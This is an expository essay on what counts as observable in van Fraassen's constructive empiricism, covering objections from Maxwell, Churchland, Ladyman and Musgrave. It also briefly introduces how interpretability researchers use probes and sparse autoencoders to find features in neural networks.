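# What counts as observable: unaided human senses, instruments and the insides of neural networks

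## What the dispute over observation is about

In the philosophy of science, the observable is what people can observe, and philosophers disagree about what that includes. Bas van Fraassen, whose book *The Scientific Image* (1980) framed the current debate, holds that only what humans could perceive with their unaided senses is observable. Most of his critics hold that microscopes and other instruments let people observe much more. The underlying question is how much of a successful theory a person who accepts it has to believe. The same disagreement has since arisen in research on artificial neural networks, where researchers use one computer program to look for "features" inside another.

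Three cases show where the difficulty lies. The first is Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter. ESA's *Jupiter through a telescope* (2023) shows it in a picture that astronomers at the agency made in September 2010 by filming Jupiter for 15 seconds through an 8-inch telescope and stacking the frames. Nobody has yet been close enough to see Ganymede as a globe with the naked eye, but an astronaut in orbit around Jupiter could.

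A paramecium is a single-celled pond organism that looks like a speck at best to the naked eye. A microscope shows its shape and some of its parts. Travelling closer would not let a person see these unaided, because they are too small for the human eye.

An electron can leave a visible track in a cloud chamber, a box filled with cold alcohol vapour. The University of Oxford's *Cloud chamber* describes a demonstration in which dry ice chills the base, propanol vapour sinks from the top, and after a few moments wispy streaks of cloud form along the paths of charged particles. Visitors see the streaks, but no one can see the electron from any distance or through any lens.

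To perceive something is to have the thing itself present to the senses. To detect it is to establish with an instrument that it is there, whether or not this also counts as observing it. To infer it is to reach a conclusion about it by reasoning from something else. Someone looking into a cloud chamber can do all three. They perceive a streak and, by means of the chamber, detect that a charged particle has passed. Identifying the particle as an electron requires inference, because muons, which have 207 times the electron's mass, leave streaks too, and about 10,000 of them cross each square metre every minute at sea level. To tell the two apart, a physicist has to reason from the look of the track and from a theory of how light and heavy particles move through vapour.

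Nearly everyone counts Ganymede as observable and few people count the electron, but they disagree about the paramecium. Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, grants that instruments detect things but denies that all detection is observation, because he takes observation to be perception, and perception to be something people can do without instruments. Gava, in *Do Constructive Empiricists See Paramecia Too?*, imagines a student at a microscope who says that she is observing a paramecium. Van Fraassen has to correct her, but Gava points out that almost no working scientist would.

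### Why one side needs a line

Scientific realism is the view that science aims at true theories, including what they imply about unobservable things. A realist who accepts atomic theory therefore believes that atoms exist. Earlier opponents of realism, including the logical positivists, often avoided such beliefs by reading theories non-literally, treating talk of electrons as a roundabout way of talking about laboratory results. Van Fraassen reads theories literally but gives up the belief. His position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things and events are true. In his sense, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working with it.

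This is a thesis about the aim of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that a constructive empiricist may still believe in electrons and regard that belief as more than science requires. The same article cites a 2020 survey by James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén which suggests that practising scientists' attitudes largely fit van Fraassen's account of acceptance. If Gava is right, hardly any of those scientists would share van Fraassen's account of the microscope.

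Constructive empiricists have to say what is observable, because their position has no content until they do. Theoundary matters less to realists, who believe what a well-supported theory says about both observable and unobservable things. If everything counted as observable, empirical adequacy would be the same as truth, and constructive empiricism would be no different from realism. Van Fraassen and Bradley Monton also reject the view that only what people have actually observed matters, because scientists would then have no scientific reason to run an experiment that produces a phenomenon nobody has seen before. The line therefore has to fall somewhere between these extremes. It can be blurred, like the line between bald and not bald, provided that there are clear cases on either side.

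Van Fraassen's more exact definition of empirical adequacy also depends on the line. He presents a theory as a family of mathematical structures, its models, and marks certain parts of each model as candidates for representing observable phenomena. The theory is empirically adequate if, in at least one model, the marked parts have the same structure as everything that experimental and measurement reports can describe. Deciding which parts to mark requires some view of what people can observe. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), a draft chapter by the philosopher of science John Norton, gives an example. A theory of mass may allow a mass to be any positive real number, but a weighing returns a figure with finitely many digits, which is always a rational number. The rational values are the marked part. Someone who accepts this theory in van Fraassen's sense believes that the weighings fit it,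 but need not believe that anything has a mass of exactly π units.

### Words and things

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "observable" itself. In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap warns that philosophers and physicists use it differently. By his account, philosophers reserve the word for properties that the senses perceive directly, such as blue, hard and hot. Physicists apply it to any quantity they can measure in a fairly simple and direct way, such as a temperature of 80 degrees centigrade or a weight of 93 pounds. Carnap imagines the two arguing over an ammeter whose pointer stands at 5.3. The philosopher objects that the experimenter observed a pointer and inferred a current. The physicist admits the inference but replies that it is so short, and the instrument so well established, that nobody could doubt the result.

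The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* describes observation in the narrow sense as direct perception without devices or inferences. In this sense, a person reading a thermometer observes only the position of a liquid. The physicist's sense also has limits. Carnap did not think a physicist would call the mass of a single molecule observable, let alone that of an electron, because the procedures for measuring it are too complicated and indirect. He declined to say which usage was correct. He thought the cases form a continuum, which authors may divide where it suits them. Grover Maxwell had already used the idea of a continuum to object to drawing any line at all.

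Carnap wanted to use the distinction to sort scientific laws by the terms in them. "All ravens are black" and Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, contain only terms for what people can perceive or measure in a simple way. He called such laws empirical, and thought that scientists reach them by generalising from repeated observations. Scientists can't reach laws about molecules this way. People could look at stones and trees for as long as they liked, Carnap wrote, and never arrive at a molecule by generalising. Someone has to propose the molecule as a hypothesis. Scientists then link the hypothesis to measurable quantities by what he called correspondence rules, such as the rule that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. They derive an empirical law from the hypothesis and the rules, and test that law. If the law holds,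 it supports the hypothesis indirectly.

Carnap mainly asked which terms can be used to report an observation without relying on a theory. Van Fraassen asks which things people can observe. Carnap's own examples show why these questions should be kept separate, though they are easy to confuse. He notes that a chemist can define "iron" as a substance made of small crystals with a certain arrangement of atoms. That description is full of theory, but it applies to an iron bar that anyone can see. He also describes physicists who picture the molecules of a gas as tiny spheres that collide like billiard balls. "Tiny" and "sphere" are everyday words, but here they describe things no one can see.

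The distinction matters because of a well-known argument from theory-ladenness, the dependence of what people report, and perhaps of what they notice, on the theories they already hold. The strongest form of the claim, stated in a 2009 review, *The philosophy of scientific experimentation*, is that scientists plan, perform and use every experiment from the standpoint of some theory about the objects under study. In *The Terminal Obsession*, Norton recounts how critics of empiricism have concluded that no one can separate what experience supplies from what theory adds. Even if the claim about experiments is entirely true, it does not follow that there is no difference between things people can perceive and things they cannot. Ancient skywatchers took Jupiter for a wandering star, but they still saw the planet. Van Fraassen makes a similar point with a walker who trips over a marmot and takes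 it for a cat. The walker's judgement depends on what the walker knows about animals, but the thing underfoot is a marmot whatever anyone calls it. Van Fraassen accepts that all language is theory-laden. He regards the limits of human perception as facts about the human body, which physicists and biologists can investigate much as an engineer investigates the limits of a measuring device. To refute him, the argument would also need the premise that people observe a thing only if they can describe it without theory, which he has no reason to accept.

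Theory-ladenness counts against the hope of stating all evidence in a neutral vocabulary. It also sharpens a different challenge, which van Fraassen has to answer on other grounds. If reports about trees and reports about electrons both depend on theory, why should the limits of human eyesight decide which of them science aims to get right? Dependence on theory is not always a defect, however. According to *Measurement under uncertainty*, a study of early research on electrical activity in living tissue, philosophers of measurement now largely agree that a measurement gets its authority from the theory behind it. The study quotes van Fraassen in support.

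### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how much the value of one unit counts in calculating the value of the next. Training adjusts the weights through a very large number of small corrections until the outputs are good. The activations are the numbers the network computes at its internal points while processing a particular input. In ordinary use, the activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

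Anyone with access to the network can print out these numbers. The printout doesn't show how they relate to bridges, grammar or truth, and working that out is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Its basic notion is the feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a feature, as a first approximation, as a correspondence between some aspect of a network's internals and an external condition that the network exploits in carrying out a task. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons might encode properties such as red or vertical edge. This idea held up less well as networks grew, and many researchers now suppose that a feature is spread across many neurons. They identify it with a direction in activation space, meaning a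 particular pattern of proportions among the activations.

"Feature" is also ambiguous, as Williams and colleagues complain. Sometimes it refers to a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind call the internal part the vehicle of a representation and call what it stands for the content. Someone who claims that a network has a Golden Gate Bridge feature is claiming that a vehicle has a particular content, which can be false even if the vehicle certainly exists.

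Researchers look for features with several kinds of tool. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. An attribution method scores how much each input or internal part contributes to an output. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of a great many. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one intelligible feature.

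Researchers already disagree about how much such a tool establishes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that they could decode from a language model's activations whether a statement given to the model was true, and they described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected, partly because existing probes generalised badly to new material. They also argued that even a perfect probe would not be enough to identify a belief, because a state that carries information about truth is a belief only if the system also uses it, so that it drives behaviour in a way that fits its content.

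Both sides in that exchange accepted the activations but disagreed about a sentence of the form "the model represents X". Carnap's examples suggest two ways to take such a sentence. It could report an observation, like the physicist's statement that the current is 5.3, where the inference is so short and well tested that many people are content to say they observed the current. Or it could state a hypothesis, like the first statements about molecules, which no one could read off an instrument and which had to be justified by their consequences.

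## Van Fraassen's view that the observable is what unaided human senses can perceive

Carnap let people draw the line between observable and unobservable wherever it suited them on the continuum from seeing to measuring. Van Fraassen can't allow this, because on his account the line determines how much belief accepting a theory requires. In *The Scientific Image*, accepting a theory involves believing that it is right about all observable things and events, past, present and future, whether or not anyone is there to observe them. Accepting a theory of comets, for example, includes believing that it is right about comets that passed the Earth before there were people.

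### The rough guide

In the book, van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if there are circumstances in which we observe it when it is present to us. By "observe" he means perceive without instruments. He offers this test as a "rough guide to the avoidance of fallacies", not as a definition.

Ganymede counts as observable on this view, because an astronaut near its sunlit side would see a globe. This does not depend on telescopes, since Ganymede was as observable before Galileo turned one on Jupiter in 1610 as it is now. Suitable circumstances for seeing something can also require distance. Monton and van Fraassen (2003) remark in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism* that if the core of the sun existed on its own, a person would have to be far enough away from it to see it.

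On van Fraassen's view, an electron is not observable, even though it can leave a visible track in a cloud chamber. He compares this track with the vapour trail of a jet. Both are visible effects of something that passed, but a person who sees the vapour trail can look a little way ahead of it and see the jet, whereas there is nothing to see ahead of the track in the cloud chamber.

Unobservable things need not be small or exotic. Van Fraassen's later example is light. He describes a tabletop demonstration by the physicist Arthur Zajonc, in which a bulb and lenses send light into a box without illuminating anything inside it. Someone looking through a viewing port sees complete blackness until a lever moves an object into the light, and then the object appears brightly lit. Because nobody sees the light itself, only the things it makes visible, Aristotle could account for the same facts without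 treating light as a thing. In his theory, "light is present" means that the medium between the eye and the object has become transparent. A reader can agree about what everyone sees and still wonder whether there is such a thing as light, and van Fraassen points out that this reader is already using his distinction between the observable and the unobservable.

Something can be observable without being real. Van Fraassen says people are so sure there are no flying horses because one would be easy to see.

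### Whose limits they are, and who finds them out

Van Fraassen takes the "able" in "observable" to refer to the limitations of the human body as a measuring device. "Observable" is short for "observable by us", where "us" means the epistemic community, the group whose perceptual powers determine what is observable. This group is currently the human race. One person's blindness doesn't reduce what is observable, but a change in the whole community could expand it. Humans might mutate, or might decide to admit dolphins or visitors from another planet. Van Fraassen accepts that what people believe when they accept a theory would then change too.

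Norton finds this view baffling. Migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. If humans acquired that sense, constructive empiricism would permit belief in the field, but it doesn't permit that belief now, even for people who have mapped the field in detail with compass needles and may well know more about it than the birds do. Norton's example challenges the importance van Fraassen gives to the line between observable and unobservable, as does the familiar question of why size should count for more than distance. The example doesn't show that there is no such line, since having a magnetic sense is plainly different from not having one.

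The limits of unaided perception have to be found by experiment, not by philosophical reflection. *The Deep Black Sea* (Muller 2005), which defends the coherence of van Fraassen's position, draws on laboratory studies of eyesight. People can just separate black and white lines when the width of a line subtends about one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) at the eye. They can notice a break in a single black line when its upper half is displaced sideways by only three seconds of arc, which is twenty times smaller. The acuity of the eye therefore depends on the task. Such experiments can establish how far unaided eyesight reaches, but not that "observe" ought to mean "perceive without instruments". That part of van Fraassen's view is a philosophical proposal and needs a philosophical defence.

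The line is also blurred, and Richard Creath objected that van Fraassen uses it to separate belief from mere acceptance, two attitudes he treats as sharply distinct. Muller (2004), in *Can a Constructive Empiricist Adopt the Concept of Observability?*, proposes that when in doubt about a case such as a speck at the very edge of visibility, a constructive empiricist should accept but not believe. He compares this rule to the principle that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A constructive empiricist who follows it will sometimes withhold belief in something that people can in fact see. Muller thinks this matters little, because the things philosophers argue about, such as electrons, force fields and black holes, are far from the line.

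Constructive empiricism doesn't forbid anyone to believe in electrons. Van Fraassen calls someone who believes accepted science to be true a scientific gnostic, and someone who believes only that it is empirically adequate a scientific agnostic. A constructive empiricist can be either, whereas realists think that only the gnostic has understood what science is about. The aim of an activity in this sense is different from the participants' motives. Checkmate counts as winning at chess even if people play for money or fame.

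### Accepting without believing

Someone who accepts a theory in van Fraassen's sense commits to dealing with new phenomena within its framework, and bets that this can be done without giving up the theory. Van Fraassen adds that scientists use the theory to design experiments, require new theories to be compatible with it, and answer questions in its terms. A physicist who says that an electron struck the screen doesn't add a disclaimer each time, so such talk isn't evidence that the physicist believes in electrons.

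Richard Healey objects that scientists accept many theories they know to be wrong about some observable phenomena. By van Fraassen's definition of acceptance, those scientists either make a mistake or don't accept the theories at all. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that acceptance comes in degrees. A physicist can be strongly committed to a theory that fits most of the phenomena, and only unqualified acceptance requires believing that it fits all of them. This answers the objection, but it also means that scientists hardly ever accept a theory without qualification.

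Paul Teller, another philosopher of science, says that full-blooded belief and full-blooded acceptance amount to the same thing. *Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism* illustrates this view with two physicians who examine a sample from a patient called Jones under a microscope. One believes that she sees bacteria. The other, Anne, says that she sees oval blobs with dark shadows, and that these indicate one treatment rather than another, but she is agnostic about whether they are bacteria. The two make the same diagnosis, prescribe the same drugs and would carry out the same experiments. Jones might be unable to tell them apart unless they talked about philosophy.

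In reply, van Fraassen points out that a theory could be right about everything observable and wrong about the rest, so anyone who realises this can believe that the theory is empirically adequate without believing that it is true. He also thinks that people already distinguish the two attitudes by the reasons they allow for each. Someone who believes in angels only because the idea is comforting has made a mistake, since comfort doesn't make angels any likelier, but someone who accepts a scientific theory because it is simple or unifies a scattered field hasn't gone wrong in the same way. Teller answered that people do believe a good deal for such reasons. Van Fraassen granted this, and said that these are still beliefs, because whether an attitude is a belief depends on the attitude itself and not on why a person has it.

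That concession makes a person's reasons a poor test of which attitude they have, but the logical point still holds. The example of the two physicians also weakens van Fraassen's view less than it seems to. If Anne can do everything her colleague does, then practising medicine doesn't require believing in bacteria, which is close to what van Fraassen set out to show. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to tell from scientists' work which of the two attitudes they have.

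### The case for stopping at empirical adequacy

The simplest argument for constructive empiricism is that calling a theory empirically adequate is a weaker claim than calling it true. Both claims go beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever make every measurement. But van Fraassen argues that someone who risks being wrong by accepting the weaker claim isn't obliged to take the bigger risk of accepting the stronger one.

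Van Fraassen holds that reason leaves people a good deal of freedom, so believing more than that a theory is empirically adequate need not be irrational. As Gideon Rosen has pointed out, a general ban on going beyond the evidence would also rule out belief in empirical adequacy. Van Fraassen's example is the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who was convinced that light consists of particles and designed an experiment to refute Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory. The result became famous as evidence for Fresnel. Van Fraassen says that before the experiment, Poisson could believe in particles or suspend judgement without being irrational.

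Norton argues that total scepticism about induction, meaning reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, lies behind this tolerance. Van Fraassen did write in 2007 that he thought there was no such thing as induction. Norton complains that this scepticism leaves constructive empiricism with no guidance about which theories deserve acceptance, so the choice looks merely voluntary. He is right that there is a gap, because van Fraassen's account explains how much a person commits to in accepting a theory but not when the evidence makes accepting it reasonable. The comparison between the two beliefs still holds, however, because a true theory is also empirically adequate, so the probability that a theory is true can never be higher than the probability that it is empirically adequate.

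Van Fraassen's cautious account of science has to make sense of what scientists do, and he tests it on Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge of the electron. Realists say that Millikan discovered something about electrons. Van Fraassen, who calls experiment "the continuation of theory construction by other means", says that Millikan found a regularity in the observable world and used it to fill in a number that atomic theory had left open.

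Van Fraassen similarly thinks the simplicity and explanatory power that scientists value in theories are only useful, whereas realists often take them as signs of truth. He points out that false theories can explain a great deal. Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides, and Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who asked people to explain a patient's symptoms either by one disease or by a combination of two. Most chose the combination only when it was said to be ten times as common as the single disease. People evidently favor simple explanations more than the odds justify, although this doesn't show that simplicity is never a sign of truth.

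The best-known argument for realism is Hilary Putnam's claim that any other philosophy makes the success of science a miracle. Van Fraassen answers by comparing science to natural selection. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories that remain fit observable regularities. This explains why current theories have a good record, but not why a particular theory goes on to succeed with phenomena quite unlike those on which scientists selected it. Realists say it succeeds because it is at least roughly true. Van Fraassen denies that every regularity must have such an explanation, and neither side has an argument on this point that the other must accept.

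Finnur Dellsén, who co-authored the survey of scientists' attitudes mentioned earlier, argued in 2024 that scientists would surely want the whole community to have sharper senses if they could. But if science aims only at truth about what the present community can observe, sharper senses would not further that aim and might reveal phenomena that refute theories now considered empirically adequate. Van Fraassen replied that science can have further aims, such as more complete theories. According to *Notes to Constructive Empiricism* (Mohler and Monton 2025), he still insists that truth about the unobservable is not one of them.

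He also asked what would happen if people with sharper senses joined the community. If the existing members could reproduce the newcomers' reports with instruments, he argued, any theory that conflicted with the reports would already conflict with the instrument readings. If they could not, they might reasonably decline to count the reports as observations. The point about instruments is good, because their readings are themselves observable and theories have to fit them. The second part of the reply is weaker, because it protects a theory by letting its supporters help decide whose reports count as observations.

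Van Fraassen's remaining argument is that his account makes sense of science "without inflationary metaphysics", by which he means belief in laws of nature, natural kinds, and objective facts about what is possible or necessary. This will not persuade readers who are comfortable with laws of nature. He wrote the book to work out what an empiricist should think about science, and he assumed that an empiricist would want to avoid such beliefs. He therefore has to explain what "observable" means without relying on them.

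### Whether the view is consistent

Several critics have argued that van Fraassen can't separate the observable from the unobservable without breaking his own rules. Michael Friedman objected in 1982 that modern physics describes observable objects as systems of elementary particles, so anyone who says that a table exists is also saying that particles exist. A constructive empiricist who believes in tables therefore seems unable to stay agnostic about particles. Andre Kukla, in a study of the debate, called the objection devastating.

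Muller thinks this objection overlooks the difference between acceptance and belief. A constructive empiricist who sees a diamond believes that it exists. She also accepts a theory that says it consists of about 10²³ carbon atoms, but she doesn't believe that statement, because it is partly about atoms. Her belief and the accepted statement together imply only that she should accept that there are atoms. The reply works even if the diamond is nothing but carbon atoms. People who saw Jupiter and believed that it was bright did not thereby believe that a giant planet was bright, although Jupiter is a giant planet.

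James Ladyman's objection concerns the word "if" in the rough guide. In elementary logic, an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. Muller shows that, on this reading, a microbe near the bottom of the deep ocean is observable. No human has ever been face to face with it, so "If the microbe is in front of us, we see it" is true. The same reasoning makes nearly everything else in the universe observable. The guide therefore has to mean that we *would* see the thing if it *were* in front of us. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something false were true.

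Van Fraassen holds that counterfactuals are not objectively true or false, because their truth depends on what the speaker holds fixed. For example, "If Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if the speaker holds fixed that the fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder, and it is false if the speaker also holds fixed that Tom is terrified of explosions and would disconnect the fuse before lighting it. But van Fraassen also holds that it is an objective fact that Jupiter's moon Ganymede is observable. Ladyman argued in 2000 that these claims conflict. If the fact that Ganymede is observable implies that people would see it from nearby, then at least one counterfactual is objectively true, and van Fraassen is committed to the facts about mere possibilities that he wanted to avoid.

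Monton and van Fraassen reply that the implication holds only in a context. A speaker can say "If you had looked in that drawer you would have seen the letter", needing only the fact that the letter is in the drawer and some generalisations about vision and light that the speaker takes for granted. In the same way, Phobos, a moon of Mars, is observable because of how it and human beings are constituted. They want being observable to have the same standing as being "made of brick" or "75 feet long", despite the suffix "-able". They add that if Ladyman were right, the thesis about the aim of science would still stand, and the difficulty would affect only those who, like van Fraassen, want to hold it without believing in objective possibilities.

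In 2004 Ladyman answered that if the generalisations merely summarise what has happened, they can't support claims about what would have happened. People may always have seen large, well-lit objects that were close to them, but none of those cases involves an object that no one will ever approach. To conclude that people would see such an object if they were close to it, one has to assume that the generalisation holds for reasons that extend to unrealised cases, which amounts to treating it as a law of nature. This objection seems right, and the example of the letter doesn't answer it. The speaker feels entitled to say what would have happened because she takes the connection between light and sight to be more than a run of coincidences.

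In 2007, Paul Dicken proposed a different solution. A constructive empiricist can rely on counterfactuals about observability without believing them, as she does with the rest of an accepted theory. She then has no need to believe in objective possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the proposal promising. But the line between the observable and the unobservable determines which claims she should believe, and on Dicken's proposal she wouldn't believe her own view of where that line falls. Muller had already considered and rejected the option of accepting such claims without believing them. He argued that if the line is to separate objective knowledge from useful fiction, the constructive empiricist must be able to believe that it lies where she says it does.

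Muller's own approach is to remove the "if". He was responding partly to Stathis Psillos, who asked which imaginary circumstances the guide allows. Psillos questioned why it should allow a flight to Jupiter's moon Callisto but not a voyage through someone's bloodstream in a miniature submarine, whose miniature crew could presumably see blood cells. The guide could be limited to circumstances that leave people's powers of observation unchanged, but then one has to know what is observable before using it. In *The Deep Black Sea*, Muller compares the problem with saying which door frames people can pass through. A frame can be defined as passable if it is at least about one metre wide and two metres high. These figures are chosen to suit human bodies, but the criterion doesn't mention people or what would happen if they tried to pass through.

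His first attempt at a similar criterion for observability requires an object to be large enough to subtend about one minute of arc at a distance of ten centimetres, or roughly 0.03 millimetres across. The object must also emit or reflect light that human eyes can detect under natural conditions. By this criterion, the deep-sea microbe is unobservable because it is too small, whether or not anyone goes near it. A large paramecium, at a few tenths of a millimetre, would meet the size condition, although van Fraassen uses paramecia as an example of the unobservable. The criterion avoids the problems raised by the submarine and the crew. It is less clear that it answers Ladyman, since the only reason to choose 0.03 millimetres is that people could not see anything much smaller.

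Alan Musgrave argued in 1985 that a constructive empiricist can't draw the distinction between observable and unobservable things on which her position depends. Physics implies that electrons are unobservable, because they are far too small for the eye to pick out using light. The constructive empiricist accepts that physics, but she believes only what it says about observable things. The claim that electrons are unobservable is about unobservable things, so she can't believe it.

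Van Fraassen replied briefly that if electrons existed and were observable, the theory would have no place for these observable phenomena and so would not be empirically adequate. Anyone who believes that the theory is empirically adequate must therefore believe that electrons are unobservable if they exist. "I think that is enough", he wrote. Musgrave later admitted that he didn't understand the reply, and that "nobody I asked could explain it to me either".

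Muller spells out the reply and finds it insufficient. It allows the constructive empiricist to believe that electrons either don't exist or are unobservable. To conclude that they are unobservable, she would have to believe that they exist, which she isn't entitled to do. Experiments don't help, because if people look for something under every condition and never see it, she can't tell whether it is unobservable or doesn't exist.

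Muller would therefore amend the policy. Given a criterion of observability, the constructive empiricist should believe that anything failing the criterion is unobservable, but remain neutral about whether it exists. Muller and van Fraassen later replied to Musgrave together, arguing that his objection treats a theory as a set of sentences and loses its force if a theory is instead treated as a family of models.

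Van Fraassen's short reply is better than Muller allows. The distinction between observable and unobservable has to separate the claims that bear on a theory's empirical adequacy from those that don't. Electrons are not among the phenomena the theory has to fit if they don't exist, or if they exist but are unobservable, so the constructive empiricist can leave them out of account without deciding which is true. But she can't state flatly that electrons are unobservable, as nearly every exposition of the view does, unless she accepts Muller's amendment. That seems a small concession, because a belief about what human eyes can't do commits her to nothing about the inner nature of electrons.

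All of these replies rely on science to say what people can see, which critics say is circular. Scientists would use a theory of light and vision to decide what is observable, and then use what is observable to decide whether that same theory is empirically adequate. One fear is that a theory could determine what it is tested against. Van Fraassen replies that what people can see is a fact about the world, whatever any theory implies about it. If a theory of vision implied that no one could see Ganymede from nearby, an astronaut could refute it by going there and seeing Ganymede.

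It remains a problem how anyone can know the limits of human perception, since in practice, as Monton and van Fraassen admit, people have to consult the theories they currently accept. A constructive empiricist can reply that no starting point is guaranteed to be correct, and that people have to adopt some theory of their own senses and revise it when experience conflicts with it. That is a reasonable answer when a theory implies that people can see something and they then fail to see it. The opposite mistake could last much longer, because people who accepted a theory that wrongly placed something beyond human sight would have no reason to look for it.

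## The objection that the line is arbitrary

Even if scientists could find exactly where unaided human perception ends, a critic could still ask why that limit should matter to anyone's view of science. Grover Maxwell raised this question in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), where he argued against philosophers who regarded things too small to see as convenient fictions. Van Fraassen answered him in part of *The Scientific Image*.

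### Maxwell's continuum

Maxwell imagines a scientist living before the invention of the microscope who notices that some diseases spread between people by touch, or through objects that a sick person has handled. Lice spread in much the same way, so he supposes that creatures too small to see, which he names "crobes", carry these diseases. He persuades people to avoid the sick and to disinfect what the sick have touched, and far fewer people die. Philosophers still object to the crobes, and some say they are a fiction that helps scientists organise facts about who falls ill. Then someone invents the compound microscope, and people who look through it report creatures like those the scientist described.

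Crobes can't have started to exist when someone ground the right lenses, so if the microscope shows them, a philosopher who called them fictions was wrong. The philosopher might deny that the microscope shows them, but Maxwell's best-known argument is meant to rule out that reply. He arranges ways of looking in a series that starts with looking through a vacuum, followed by a window pane, spectacles, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power microscope. Each differs so little from the next that seeing doesn't seem to stop at any single step. Someone who excludes glass altogether has to say that people don't see objects through spectacles, and even air bends light slightly.

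Maxwell also describes a range of molecules, from hydrogen, which is far too small to see, through proteins, to a large crystal such as a diamond, which a chemist can treat as a single molecule and which anyone can see. Nobody would say that molecules become more real as they get larger. He adds that a person might one day be born who can see ultraviolet light or X-rays. He concludes that where people draw the line depends on human physiology, what people know at the time and the instruments they happen to have, so it has no bearing on what exists.

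### Opening the window

Van Fraassen grants that there is a continuum but denies that this makes the line unreal, since almost every distinction people make has borderline cases. His example, taken from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, is that touching one's mother's toe is different from incest, though only by degree.

This answers only part of Maxwell's argument. Maxwell also claimed that any place along the series would do as well as any other, which is a more serious objection than that the line is blurred. Van Fraassen's more interesting reply, in *The Scientific Image*, is that Maxwell's series consists of ways of looking, whereas the question is which things people can observe. Someone who sees a tree through a window could open the window and see it without the glass. Someone who sees a bird through binoculars could walk up to it, and an astronaut could travel to the moons of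 Jupiter and see them without a telescope. Towards the end of the series this stops being possible. Someone who sees a bacterium through a high-power microscope can't put the microscope aside and see it by moving closer.

So there is a rule for dividing Maxwell's series that doesn't depend on how much glass is between the eye and the object. It leaves some doubtful cases among things at the edge of visibility, but it clearly puts spectacles and telescopes on the same side.

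Van Fraassen treats the person with X-ray vision in a similar way. A giant could carry the Empire State Building, but that doesn't make it portable, because "portable" means that people like us can carry it. "Observable" likewise depends on what people are like now.

The rule doesn't explain why people should trust instruments more in one case than in another. Gava (2018), in *How to Save van Fraassen's Own Antirealism*, discusses Angus Menuge's question of whether people observe foxes when they use an infra-red camera in pitch darkness. One reason to say yes is that they would see the foxes unaided if there were enough light, but in the dark only their confidence in the camera supports that belief. Philip Hanson and Edwin Levy made a related complaint in an early review of *The Scientific Image*. They asked why accepting a theory about the moons of Jupiter should differ from accepting one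 about bacteria, since no one had observed those moons directly.

Van Fraassen can answer that theories about moons and theories about bacteria both have to fit the images, but differ in how much of the theory a person who accepts it has to believe. This answer is consistent, but it means that the line has nothing to do with how reliable instruments are. Someone may trust a microscope as much as a telescope and still, on van Fraassen's account, accept bacteriology without believing in bacteria.

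Van Fraassen also agrees with Maxwell that whether people can observe a thing has nothing to do with whether it exists, but he says that it can still matter to what people should believe when they accept a theory. Maxwell's story therefore works well against philosophers who say that there are no crobes, but much less well against someone who has no opinion about them. The story also shows that van Fraassen's constructive empiricist could remain agnostic about crobes even after every doctor in the country had looked through a microscope.

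### Why distance should matter less than size

Paul Churchland, in *The Ontological Status of Observables* (1985), accepts that people can perceive some things and not others, but denies that this has the importance van Fraassen gives it. People may fail to observe a thing because it is too far away or long past, or because it is too small, too brief or too faint, or gives off radiation of the wrong wavelength. Van Fraassen treats a distant moon as observable and a nearby virus as unobservable. Churchland thinks this reflects only that people can move around but can't change their size. He imagines intelligent trees that can't move but can alter their own senses at will. A philosopher among them might readily believe in very small things and be sceptical about very distant ones.

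The example is less damaging than it looks, because van Fraassen's line doesn't depend on what people can control. Gava (2024), in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, gives the example of a meteorite that struck a planet outside the solar system on the day of Socrates' death sentence, which counts as observable although no one can now go and watch. In 1985 van Fraassen distinguished between special limits on observation, which come from the human body, and general limits in space and time, which come from relativity theory. Moving a human observer to another planet doesn't change the human body, but shrinking the observer to the size of a virus does. The same principle would let the trees count distant things as observable, because a tree would keep its senses if someone moved it.

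Churchland can reply that this explains how van Fraassen draws the line but not why it matters. If the evidence for viruses is as good as the evidence for distant moons, it seems odd that which of them we should believe in would depend on the observer's body. Van Fraassen claims that truth about observable things is enough for science to succeed, and he never claimed that the evidence for viruses was worse. He therefore needs a reason for setting the standard of success at this point. His reason comes from his reply to critics who think he should have set it lower.

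### Who belongs to the community

In his other, better-known example, Churchland imagines humanoid creatures born with an electron microscope over the left eye. The microscope is made of living tissue and projects its image onto a humanlike retina, and the rest of their nervous system is like ours. A virus would presumably be as visible to them as a mouse is to us. Philosophers could invent such creatures for almost anything humans can't see, so it seems that anything might count as observable.

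Van Fraassen replied that the answer depends on whether the humanoids belong to our epistemic community. If people have accepted them, then "us" already includes them, and whatever they can observe is observable. If not, the humanoids are reliable indicators, like thermometers. People can learn that the humanoids' reports match the readings of other instruments without concluding that the humanoids see anything. Van Fraassen also complained that Churchland tells the story as an all-knowing spectator, because Churchland begins by saying that the humanoids see through their microscopes, which people who met them would have to find out.

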